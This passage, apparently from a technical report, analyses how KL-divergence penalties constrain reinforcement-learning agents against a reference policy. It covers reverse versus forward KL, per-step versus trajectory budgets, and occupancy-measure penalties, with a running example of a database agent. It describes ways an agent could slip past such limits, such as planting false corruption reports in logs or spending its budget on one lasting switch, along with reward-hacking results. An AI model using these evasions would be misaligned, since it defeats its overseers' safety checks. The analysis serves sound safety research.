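$$r-\beta\ln\frac{P}{Q}-\beta-\lambda=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{Q\,e^{r/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum Q\,e^{r/\beta}$$

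*EXACT* (2026) follows the same steps and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so there is only one solution. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the solution to show that r − β ln(P/Q) is the same for every response at the optimum. The agent has shifted probability toward high-reward responses until the penalty on each response exactly cancels its advantage.

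For forward KL the penalty is β Σ Q ln(Q/P), and the same procedure gives

$$r+\beta\frac{Q}{P}-\lambda=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{\beta\,Q}{\lambda-r}$$

where λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the inverse-linear reweighting. It needs two conditions that the exponential form, at least with finitely many options, does not. Rewards must have a maximum, because λ has to exceed every one of them. And the reference must give enough probability to the best options. If it gives none to the single best one, with reward $r_{\max}$, the sum can fall short of one even at the smallest allowed λ. The agent then puts all the missing probability on that option:

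$$P(\text{best})=1-\sum\frac{\beta\,Q}{r_{\max}-r}$$

So an agent under a forward KL penalty may spend most of its time on something the reference never does.

*Beyond Reverse KL*, which *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) applies to learning from human preferences, covers both cases with one formula.

 

A whole family of measures, the f-divergences, has the form Σ Q f(P/Q) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0, and the best policy under any of them is

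$$P=Q\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

as long as the derivative f′ has an inverse and the conditions above hold. Reverse KL is the case f(u) = u ln u, and forward KL is f(u) = −ln u. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) stresses that the optimum changes with f, so a team that swaps one divergence for another is training toward a different policy. There is also a practical reason for the popularity of reverse KL. When a method learns from comparisons between two answers, the awkward constant Z cancels under reverse KL, and *Beyond Reverse KL* shows that it does not under the others.

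The next table uses the earlier example of an agent whose flawed proxy gives some extra reward for wiping the data. Here β = 1, and the reference wipes the data once in a million episodes.

| Extra proxy reward for a wipe | Wipes under a reverse KL penalty | Wipes under a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 80% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 90% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 95% |

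If the reference never wiped the data, the reverse KL column would be all zeros, while the forward KL column would be the same from the third row on. Forward KL does slightly better in the last row, leaving 5% of episodes for ordinary work compared with 0.2% under reverse KL. As the flaw grows, the share of the reference's behavior shrinks in inverse proportion under forward KL and exponentially under reverse KL. The slower decline doesn't help anyone whose data are gone, but it matters for keeping good habits.

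### Covering every mode or settling on one

Researchers usually call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where modes are separate clusters of likely behavior. These labels come from cases in which the agent can't copy the reference exactly. If it can, both divergences reach zero at the same policy.

Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner's steering distribution is a bell curve of fixed width, so it can't match both choices. Minimizing forward KL centers the curve between the two sides to give each some probability, which sends the car into the obstacle. Minimizing reverse KL centers it on one side. Behavior cloning, the standard way to build a policy from demonstrations, minimizes forward KL.

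Ke and colleagues tested this on a problem with three actions, in which the expert picks a or b with equal probability and never c. The learner must choose among a policy A that picks a, a policy B that picks b, and a policy M that mixes all three. If A and B never pick any other action, and M picks a and b 10% of the time each and c the remaining 80%, then A and B are each 0.69 nat from the expert in reverse KL and M is infinitely far. In forward KL, A and B are infinitely far and M is only 1.61 nats away, so a learner that minimizes forward KL chooses M, which picks the wrong action 80% of the time. Ke and colleagues found this pattern here and in a small grid world with an undesirable square in the middle, although reverse KL stopped favoring a single mode when the controls were very noisy. Their larger robot simulations don't test the claim, since the demonstrations had only one mode.

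Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, expected reverse KL to do better because it is mode-seeking. They compared two imitation methods that differ in the direction of KL, on four simulated robots with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. When the robots sampled their actions, the forward KL version had the higher average score in all twelve comparisons. On the ant-shaped robot with four demonstrations, it scored 5,525 against 4,598. They concluded little from this because, they say, either method can beat the other with enough tuning, and because their experts had only one way of moving. They left the mode-seeking hypothesis open.

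*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) favors reverse KL on theoretical grounds, but for improving an agent's policy rather than measuring its distance from reference behavior. Many training methods repeatedly build a target policy that gives more probability to actions with higher estimated value, then move the agent toward it. The paper proves that reducing the reverse KL to this target, on a suitable average over states, guarantees that the agent gets no worse. It also shows with a counterexample that reducing the forward KL can make the agent worse, unless the reduction is large enough and some further assumptions hold. In experiments with continuous actions, forward KL led to more exploration and a somewhat worse final policy, but the paper found no significant difference on standard benchmarks. These results don't show which direction keeps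 an agent safe, because the target comes from the agent's own value estimates and nobody has vetted it.

### Why the language-model experiments disagree

Three recent comparisons on language models gave different results. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on math problems with a penalty toward a frozen reference and found that reverse KL worked better. In one version of the comparison, the model solved 84.8% of the problems in the MATH500 set in at least one of sixteen attempts under reverse KL, and 75.6% under forward KL. Reverse KL also did better on four of the other five sets. The exception was the 2025 problems of the AIME, a contest for American high-school students, where the model solved 18.9% under forward KL and 11.8% under reverse KL.

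In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that forward KL did much better than reverse KL with a 14-billion-parameter model, also on math. To build the reference at each step, they take the model's own distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), delete every token less than 2% as likely as the top one, and rescale the rest. The aim is to stop training from wiping out words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which are unlikely at any given point but often begin a new line of reasoning. The penalty applies only to rare tokens that survived the deletion and that training was about to make rarer.

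Reverse KL could hardly have worked with that reference, which gives the deleted tokens zero probability although the model doesn't. The exact reverse KL is therefore infinite whenever the filter has deleted anything. Forward KL is −ln of the share of the model's probability that the filter keeps, or 0.02 nat if it removes 2%. Huang and colleagues say more loosely that reverse KL forces strict imitation of a target that was only a rough guide.

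Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using a running average of the model's own recent weights as the reference. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. When they added a term that rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely, accuracy with reverse KL rose to 42.5%, while accuracy with forward KL barely changed. This suggests that forward KL helped by making the model more random, and that other methods can do this just as well.

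Yao and colleagues suspect that forward KL did worse in their experiment because it kept the model more random than is useful for math. The researchers largely agree about what forward KL does, but whether they wanted that effect depended on what the reference was for. Yao and colleagues used a competent model as the reference, so it was worth keeping the agent to answers that were likely under that model. In the other two experiments, the reference was the agent's own recent behavior and was meant to keep options from disappearing. The models, tasks and training details also differed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. All three experiments measured correct answers, not harm.

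### Which direction for which purpose

Reverse KL is the better choice for avoiding novel harm because it grows without limit as an act the agent takes becomes rarer under the reference, while forward KL is barely affected by such acts. Chi-squared and the maximum ratio, in the form given earlier, have the same orientation as reverse KL and are stricter. Infinite values rarely occur in practice, though, because a learned reference seldom gives anything a probability of exactly zero.

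Preserving safe habits is less simple. Suppose the reference habitually asks an administrator to confirm before it deletes a database table, refuses dangerous requests, or adds warnings. The table shows how far an agent can cut back such a habit within a limit of 0.1 nat.

| How often the reference shows the habit | Lowest rate under a reverse KL limit | Lowest rate under a forward KL limit |
|---|---|---|
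| 99% | 92% | 87% |
| 50% | 28% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.00002% |

I would not have guessed the top row from the slogans.

Reverse KL protects a nearly universal habit slightly better than forward KL does, because an agent that drops the habit must do something the reference rarely did. If the reference asks for confirmation 99% of the time, an agent that never asks has a reverse KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Dropping a habit that the reference shows 1% of the time gives a reverse KL of only 0.01 nat.

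Forward KL preserves the less common habits better, but a limit of 0.1 nat is far too loose to preserve the habit in the last row. Its advantage is clearer in the penalty form. Suppose a language model adds a warning to 1% of its answers, and users dislike warnings, so each warning lowers the proxy reward by 10 points. With β = 1, the best policy under forward KL still adds a warning to 0.09% of answers, while under reverse KL the rate falls to about one answer in two million. Forward KL is therefore the better choice for preserving a minority habit that the reward penalizes, although it lost nine-tenths of the warnings here.

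Where the designer measures the distance matters at least as much as the direction of the KL. If requests to delete a live table come up in one episode in a thousand, and an agent goes from asking for confirmation 99% of the time to 1%, the KL divergence on those requests is 4.5 nats in either direction. Averaged over all episodes, it is only 0.0045 nats. A separate limit for a set of dangerous requests would catch this change, which an overall limit would miss.

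A forward KL penalty on everything the agent does also preserves the reference's faults. If the reference wipes the database once in a million episodes, an agent that never does so is infinitely far from it in forward KL. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general result for tasks with right and wrong answers. If the reference is sometimes wrong, the optimal policy under a penalty on the full KL, in either direction, is also sometimes wrong. With a reference that is right 60% of the time, a reward of 1 for a right answer and β = 1, the formulas above give an optimal accuracy of 80% under reverse KL and 77% under forward KL. At β = 0.1, they give 99.997% and 96%.

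The remedy in that work, called CoKL, applies forward KL only to the distribution among correct answers. The agent may then abandon wrong answers freely, and it pays only if it changes the mix of correct ones. In tests on several sizes of model, this kept old abilities while allowing new learning better than the usual penalties did. But the tests were about abilities, and the method would need a change before it could protect refusals. CoKL deliberately leaves the total probability of correct answers to the reward. If "correct" meant "refuses", a reward that favored compliance could drive refusals down without any penalty, as long as the remaining ones were worded in the same proportions. The paper gives the term that CoKL removes:

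$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^+\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q^+\|P^+)-\ln Z_P$$

Here $Q^+$ and $P^+$ are the two policies restricted to approved answers, and $Z_P$ is the total probability the agent gives to approved answers. A designer would want to keep the last term for a safety habit. It is zero for an agent that always refuses a dangerous request, 0.69 for one that refuses half the time, and 4.6 for one that refuses 1% of the time.

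### Using both

Some measures mix the two directions. The best known, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a bad choice for safety. It compares each policy with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, so even behavior the reference never shows gets only a finite penalty. If an agent wipes the data in 1% of episodes and the reference never does, the divergence is only 0.0035 nats. The sum of reverse and forward KL is infinite whenever either policy does something the other never does, but a single weight sets the penalty both for adding new behavior and for dropping the reference's behavior, including its faults.

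*FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) uses both directions in turn to train simulated robots. It first finds the best action distribution within a reverse KL limit from the policy that collected the latest data. It then fits the network to that distribution with forward KL, so that the network covers several good actions instead of settling on one. The reference policy is updated as the agent learns, so the limit is there to keep training stable, not to make the agent cautious. Anyone using this scheme with a frozen reference would need to check the reverse KL between the fitted network and the reference, because a fit that is off by only 0.01 nat in forward KL may give 1% of its probability to actions the target distribution rules out (second row of the first table above).

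A safer combination applies reverse KL to everything the agent does and forward KL only to selected requests. A reverse KL limit would keep the database agent from acts the reference would hardly ever perform. On a list of requests where the reference is known to ask for confirmation, the agent would also have a forward KL penalty toward the reference's approved responses, including the $\ln Z_P$ term. The list will miss some situations, and there only the reverse KL limit protects the agent's good habits. That limit works well for habits the reference almost always shows but barely works for others.

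## Limiting divergence per step or over the whole trajectory

Even a small reverse KL of 0.01 nat per command adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 commands. This follows from the chain rule for KL, but only if the per-command figure is averaged over the situations the agent reaches when following its own policy.

### How the steps add up

Let $h_t$ be the history at step t, meaning everything the agent has seen and done before its t-th action, and let H be the horizon. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product with one factor for each action and one for each response of the environment. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy took it, so its factors cancel when we compare the two policies:

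$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t|h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|h_t)}$$

Averaging both sides over the trajectories that the agent produces gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|h_t)\big)\Big]$$

The trajectory KL is therefore the sum of the per-step KLs, and by the data-processing inequality this total limits how far the probabilities of outcomes can move from the reference's. In the next table, the average stays at 0.01 nat per command as the episode gets longer, and we assume that the reference wipes the data once in a million episodes at every length.

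| Commands per episode | Trajectory KL (nats) | Highest wipe rate it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 76% |
| 1,400 | 14 | 100% |

The same arithmetic can go wrong in training code. If the code gives the reward once per transcript but averages the KL penalty over tokens, the penalty per nat shrinks as transcripts get longer, so one large deviation in a long transcript incurs almost no penalty.

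### Whose histories to average over

The histories in the chain rule come from the agent. Using the reference's histories instead gives a different quantity. A firm can usually compute that quantity without running the agent, because it has a log of reference episodes on which to calculate both policies' probabilities.

Suppose the database can be wiped only from a maintenance console. The reference opens the console in one episode in a thousand and then wipes the data one time in a thousand, so it wipes the data in one episode in a million. The agent opens the console in one episode in a hundred and then always wipes the data.

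| Part of the reverse KL (nats) | Over the agent's histories | Over the reference's histories |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the console | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Acting inside it | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Total | 0.083 | 0.021 |

The second column leaves out three-quarters of the divergence because the reference rarely enters the console. With a limit of 0.1 nat computed that way, the agent could wipe the data in 3.6% of episodes, three times the rate possible under the same limit on the true trajectory KL. If the log contained no episode in which the reference opened the console, what the agent did there would not count toward the limit.

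The chain rule for forward KL averages the per-step forward KL over histories from the reference. Per-step reverse KL averaged over the reference's histories therefore equals neither the forward nor the reverse KL over the whole trajectory. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) use the forward chain rule in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* to analyze how language models learn to predict text.

Sometimes people make the substitution knowingly. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steer a frozen model by adding vectors to its internal state just before it chooses each word. The exact penalty is hard to optimize because each added vector also changes the text that later words depend on, so they use a quadratic approximation averaged over text from the unsteered model. They prove that its gradient is accurate to first order when the steering is small,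 but warn that this guarantees nothing for large interventions. A capable agent pursuing a flawed reward is likely to depart far enough from the reference model that the guarantee wouldn't apply.

### Averages, totals and caps

Even a correct average can hide the one command that matters. Here are three agents, each compared with the reference over 1,000 commands:

- The approver copies the reference except at one command, where a migration tool offers to erase the old data. The reference accepts once in a million times, and the approver always accepts.
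- The dripper issues a wipe command with probability 0.08% at every step, where the reference does so once in a billion. After a wipe it copies the reference.
- The stylist words every query a little differently and is otherwise identical to the reference.

| Agent | Average per command (nats) | Largest at any command | Total | Episodes with a wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | 0.014 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 100% |
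| Dripper | 0.007 | 0.01 | 6.9 | 55% |
| Stylist | 0.010 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 in a million |

The harmless agent's average divergence lies between those of the two dangerous agents, so no threshold on the average could separate it from both. A cap of 0.01 nat on every command, in every situation, would stop the approver by limiting its wipe rate to at most 0.16%, but the dripper already complies with that cap. A total budget of 0.1 nat would stop both dangerous agents, but it would also stop the harmless stylist.

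Per-command caps work better than a single budget for the whole trajectory against harms that take a long run of ordinary commands. In the earlier example, a wipe needs 20 particular commands in a row, each of which the reference picks half the time. With a cap of 0.01 nat per command, the agent can raise each probability from 50% to 57%, which lets it complete the run in about 14 episodes per million. With a single budget of 0.2 nat, the sum of those 20 caps, it could complete the run in 2.2% of episodes.

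The difference comes from when the agent diverges. Cohen and colleagues point out that the divergence over a lifetime equals the divergence up to some moment plus the average divergence afterward, so an agent that copies the reference for a while saves its allowed divergence for later. In the 20-command case, the agent diverges sharply mostly in episodes where chance has already taken it part of the way. Because the KL is an average over episodes, diverging sharply in a few of them adds little to the total.

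A stricter rule would cap the summed log-ratio in every episode, not just on average. With a cap of 10 nats, no episode could be more than $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as under the reference. The wipe rate could then not exceed 2.2%, compared with 76% when only the average is capped at 10 nats. This rule is another form of the maximum-ratio limit and has the same drawback, because it restricts useful rare acts as tightly as harmful ones.

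### How imitation errors grow with the horizon

The choice between steps and trajectories also affects how good the reference is, because the reference is usually an imitation of people. It may copy each command almost perfectly but still not copy whole episodes well.

The classical answer is pessimistic. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that a learner trained only on the demonstrator's situations suffers from compounding errors, and that its expected loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step, in situations the demonstrator would reach, and never recovers from an error. The chance that its first error comes at step t is at most ε, and that error spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

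$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, the learner spoils about 5 steps of a 100-step episode and about 370 steps of a 1,000-step one (the bound gives 500). Making the episode ten times longer therefore spoils about 75 times as many steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, agree that this bound is tight for a given per-step error rate but show that much of the growth can disappear if the analysis compares whole trajectories. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 2:

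$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum\big(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q}\big)^2$$

If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's average total reward is at most $4R\cdot D_H^2$ below the expert's. Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectory distributions, and the bound does not depend explicitly on the horizon.

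The proof uses the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever of them acts while the other only proposes actions, because their histories are identical until the first disagreement. The proof can therefore switch from situations the expert encounters to those the learner encounters without adding a factor for each step.

The learner can achieve a small Hellinger distance by minimizing the average of −ln π(a) over the expert's actions a, which is the usual way of training language models. After n demonstrations, the squared distance is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. This bound requires the expert's policy to be one of them. It is independent of the horizon H only if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, because ln|Π|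 grows with H when each step has separate parameters. If reward accrues at every step, so that R grows with H, the shortfall grows at least linearly with H. If the expert also acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the horizon in the worst case.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the learner's shortfall once the researchers put rewards on a common scale. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with string length, apparently because longer strings need a more complex policy.

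These guarantees are additive, which makes them weak for rare harms. With 10,000 demonstrations, a choice between only two policies and 95% confidence, they bound the shortfall at 0.35% of R. If the reward is 1 for intact data and 0 for a wipe, that bound allows a wipe rate thousands of times the reference's.

When no available policy matches the expert exactly, the error again depends on the horizon H. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if the best available model is at squared Hellinger distance ε² from the true distribution, next-token prediction can produce a model at squared distance on the order of ε²H. Changing the per-token loss can't remove the factor H. Another statistical method avoids this factor but is impractical to compute. For one natural class of models, they show under a standard cryptographic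 assumption that no efficient algorithm can come close to its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues get a more favorable result by measuring divergence in forward KL. They show that the trained model's divergence is at most a constant times that of the best available model, plus a sampling error that grows linearly with the horizon and shrinks with more data. They conclude that the factor H comes from the choice of Hellinger distance. They are right about the factor, but the best model's KL is itself a sum over steps. If that model diverges by 0.01 nat at each of 1,000 commands, its total divergence is 10 nats, so the bound is at least 10 nats even if the constant is one. Forward KL is also barely affected by acts that only the imitator performs.

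Noisy demonstrations make imitation harder. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose action at each step comes, with probability η, from some other distribution, while the learner tries to match the clean expert. If η is 1%, only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps is free of noise. The paper proves that once η exceeds roughly 1/H, where H is the horizon, learning from recorded demonstrations alone takes a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches, a number that grows with H² is enough. In tests on modular addition and school math problems, learners that asked in this way clearly beat learners that copied noisy recordings.

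### When the reference is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues observe that KL has no triangle inequality, so an agent can stay close to a good imitation of people and still be far from the people themselves. If the administrators never wipe the data and the reference does so once in a million episodes, the forward KL from the administrators to the reference is a millionth of a nat. An agent that wipes the data in 1% of episodes is 0.082 nat from the reference in reverse KL, but its reverse KL from the administrators is infinite.

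Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It begins with every predictor that a computer program can express, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches the demonstrators. The theorem describes what happens at the first occurrence of some event E that the imitator has never seen before. The proof runs as follows:

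1. For each program that predicts the demonstrators, write a variant that behaves identically until E occurs and afterward follows a policy that earns nearly the most reward possible.
2. The variant is longer only by the code needed to describe E, the reward function and a target value, plus a small constant. Call this extra length Δ bits. Its starting weight is then at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original program.
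3. Since E has never occurred, both programs have predicted the past equally well, and no amount of data has changed the ratio of their weights.
4. When E occurs, the variants together hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of all the weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of the reward-maximizer's actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the maximizer gives it.

An agent that switches to maximizing reward at that moment has a KL of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime. If Δ were 100 bits, the KL would be at most 69 nats. Over a million commands, that averages 0.00007 nat per command, which is below any per-command limit in normal use. A total budget of 10 nats would still allow the switch in about one lifetime in seven.

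More training data hardly helps. As the record grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but some always do. For example, a command counter reaching a trillion is easy to describe, no matter when it happens. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The bound does not depend on how trustworthy the demonstrators were.

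The theorem's assumptions are strong. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and real language models resemble it only loosely. The theorem proves that a reward-maximizing policy with low divergence exists, not that training will find it. The paper relies on a separate argument from earlier work to show that near-maximal reward is dangerous. Still, a more careful imitator would have the same problem, because it comes from justified uncertainty rather than poor prediction.

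### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues ran the teacher experiment described earlier, which rewarded positive replies from a simulated student. Mixtral, an open model trained to predict text, was the reference and also simulated the student. An empty student reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5 out of 1. The trained network received its remaining KL budget as an input and determined at each token how much of it to use.

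With total divergence limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of its budget in the first few exchanges to establish a pattern of mutual silence. After that, staying silent added almost no divergence, because a model that predicts text assigns high probability to an established pattern continuing. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more exchanges, and so more reward, into the transcript. With a 10-nat limit, it could not establish complete silence, but it used nearly all its budget moving toward it.

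GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts from the different teachers.

| Pair | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations the model imitates has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they think the agent is further from the humans than from the model.

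They also doubled the transcript length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the KL per token. Empty answers were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat one, because a larger part of the transcript came after the switch. They advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token.

This was a small experiment, with six trained agents, one task and no harm worse than rudeness. Silence was a simple pattern, but its simplicity did not come from maximizing reward, so the experiment did not test the theorem's step from high reward to simple behavior. It does clearly show how a one-time divergence from reference behavior can cause a lasting change.

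A LessWrong commenter on Cohen and colleagues' paper suggested checking that transcripts look normal at several scales, for example by comparing summaries as well as tokens. If the reference summaries come from the same imitative reference, this adds nothing to a budget on total divergence, because by the data-processing inequality summaries can't diverge more than the transcripts do. It could help if a separate model learned what summaries of real human conversations look like, because that model would find a summary like "the teacher never speaks" very unlikely.

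### An imitator that asks for help

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, the pessimistic imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator, keeps those that are still plausible given the record, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two models remain. One gives a query probability 0.9 and an index rebuild 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator gives the query 0.6 and the rebuild 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks a person what to do.

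If the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second, even though KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so an agent with a finite KL budget can't take that action either. The true model is kept with probability at least 1 − δ if the designer sets the threshold for discarding models low enough, but a lower threshold keeps more models, which makes the imitator ask more questions.

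The theory guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum over all time, so questions must become rarer but may never stop. For instance, the probability could fall as one over the square root of the number of commands, which would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million commands and 20,000 in the first hundred million. A firm could probably accept that for a database, but less easily for an agent that must react within a second.

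A bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with it. They mention using an ensemble of models instead but hesitate to endorse that where catastrophes are possible, since the ensemble might lack the one model that predicts correctly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes another Bayesian design, also theoretical so far, that doesn't depend on KL. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent assigns some probability to hugely negative ones, so after a long run of good rewards it avoids novel schemes. It also hands control to a safe mentor when the value it predicts drops.

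### What a fixed total costs on long tasks

A limit on total KL becomes more restrictive as the task gets longer. Suppose that at every command the reference chooses evenly between two ways of writing a query, and that one of them is always better. Always choosing the better one adds ln 2, or 0.69 nat, per command, so a limit of 10 nats allows only 14 such choices. If the agent spreads the 10 nats evenly over a longer task, it can still favor the better query at each command, but less strongly the longer the task is.

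| Commands per episode | Allowance per command (nats) | Share of commands written the better way |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 52% |

On the longest task the agent is barely better than the reference, although none of the changes it would make are dangerous. A fixed allowance of 0.01 nat per command would keep the share at 57% for any length, but the total would grow with the task, and so would the permitted rate of wipes. No single limit can avoid this tradeoff, because the sum includes both useful and harmful deviations.

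The chain rule does let a designer split the sum. The divergence at each command equals the divergence in the kind of command the agent chooses (query, rebuild, restore, delete) plus the average divergence in how it words a command of that kind. A designer could set a tight limit on the total divergence in kind and a loose limit, or none, on the total divergence in wording. The stylist could then write as it likes, while the approver and the dripper would still reach the limit on kind.

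But the tight budget on kinds now compares the agent only with what the reference would do in the same situation, and the agent's wording can change the situation. An agent could fill the logs with text suggesting that the data are corrupt, until the reference itself would delete everything. The agent could then delete the data without using any of the budget, because its choice of commands would match the reference's exactly.

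## Comparing the states visited instead of the actions taken

The agent that fills the logs with false reports of corruption chooses the same kinds of command as the reference would in that situation, but the reference would never have got into it. A designer can detect this by comparing how much time the agent and the reference spend in each state.

### Why equal occupancy means equal reward

If the reward at each step is a function of the state and action, a policy's average reward depends only on its occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward under every such reward function, including the true one, which nobody has written down. The earlier inequalities also hold when P and Q are the two occupancy measures. For example, if the chi-squared divergence between them is 0.1, the policies' average true rewards differ by at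 most 0.32 times the true reward's standard deviation under the reference.

The idea of matching occupancy comes from imitation learning. In 2016 Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL, a method that trains an imitator to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparing actions and comparing states with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. In their example, the agent tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so the two policies' action distributions are close, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

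This happens in a toy model where a fixed share of any deviation in glucose carries over to the next step, and each dose adds a random push with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The reference's pushes average zero, and the agent's average 0.1 unit upward because it gives less insulin. The KL between their doses is 0.005 nat at every step, but the long-run effect depends on how much of the deviation carries over.

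| Share of a deviation that carries over | Rise in average glucose (units) | Normal spread under the reference (units) | KL between long-run glucose levels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 10 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 22 | 10 |

### A guarantee about the true reward

The case for penalizing occupancy rests on a theorem about proxy rewards. Let Z be the true reward after subtracting its average under the reference and dividing by its standard deviation there, and let $\tilde Z$ be the proxy normalized the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues call the proxy r-correlated if the average of $Z\tilde Z$ over the reference's occupancy is r, for some r > 0. A learned reward qualifies, with r at least 0.8, if its mean squared error on the reference's behavior is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward.

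For any agent that does nothing the reference never does, they prove that

$$g_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

where $g_{\text{true}}$ and g are the agent's gains over the reference in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof is short:

1. The quantity $\tilde Z - rZ$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference its average is 0 and its variance is 1 − r².
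2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the reference to the agent can raise this average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.
3. So at most that much of the agent's proxy gain is spurious. The rest is r times its gain in true reward, and dividing by r gives the theorem.

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, up to 0.6 standard deviations of proxy gain may be spurious. An agent that gained 1 standard deviation on the proxy, the most possible at that distance, gained at least 0.5 in true reward. An agent that gained only 0.5 on the proxy may have lost up to 0.125 in true reward. The theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the agent's proxy gain is more than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the largest gain possible at its distance. This threshold is 60% of the largest gain for r = 0.8 and 95% for r = 0.3.

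This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus $\sigma\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. Copying the reference incurs no penalty, so an agent that actually maximizes this objective does at least as well on it as the reference, and by the theorem its true reward is at least the reference's. That rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Improvement isn't guaranteed, and for every r between 0 and 1 they construct an environment in which a better policy exists but the bound can't rise above zero. The guarantee also applies only to average reward, so a database agent could wipe the data more often than the reference does and make up for it with better ordinary work.

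### Training with a discriminator

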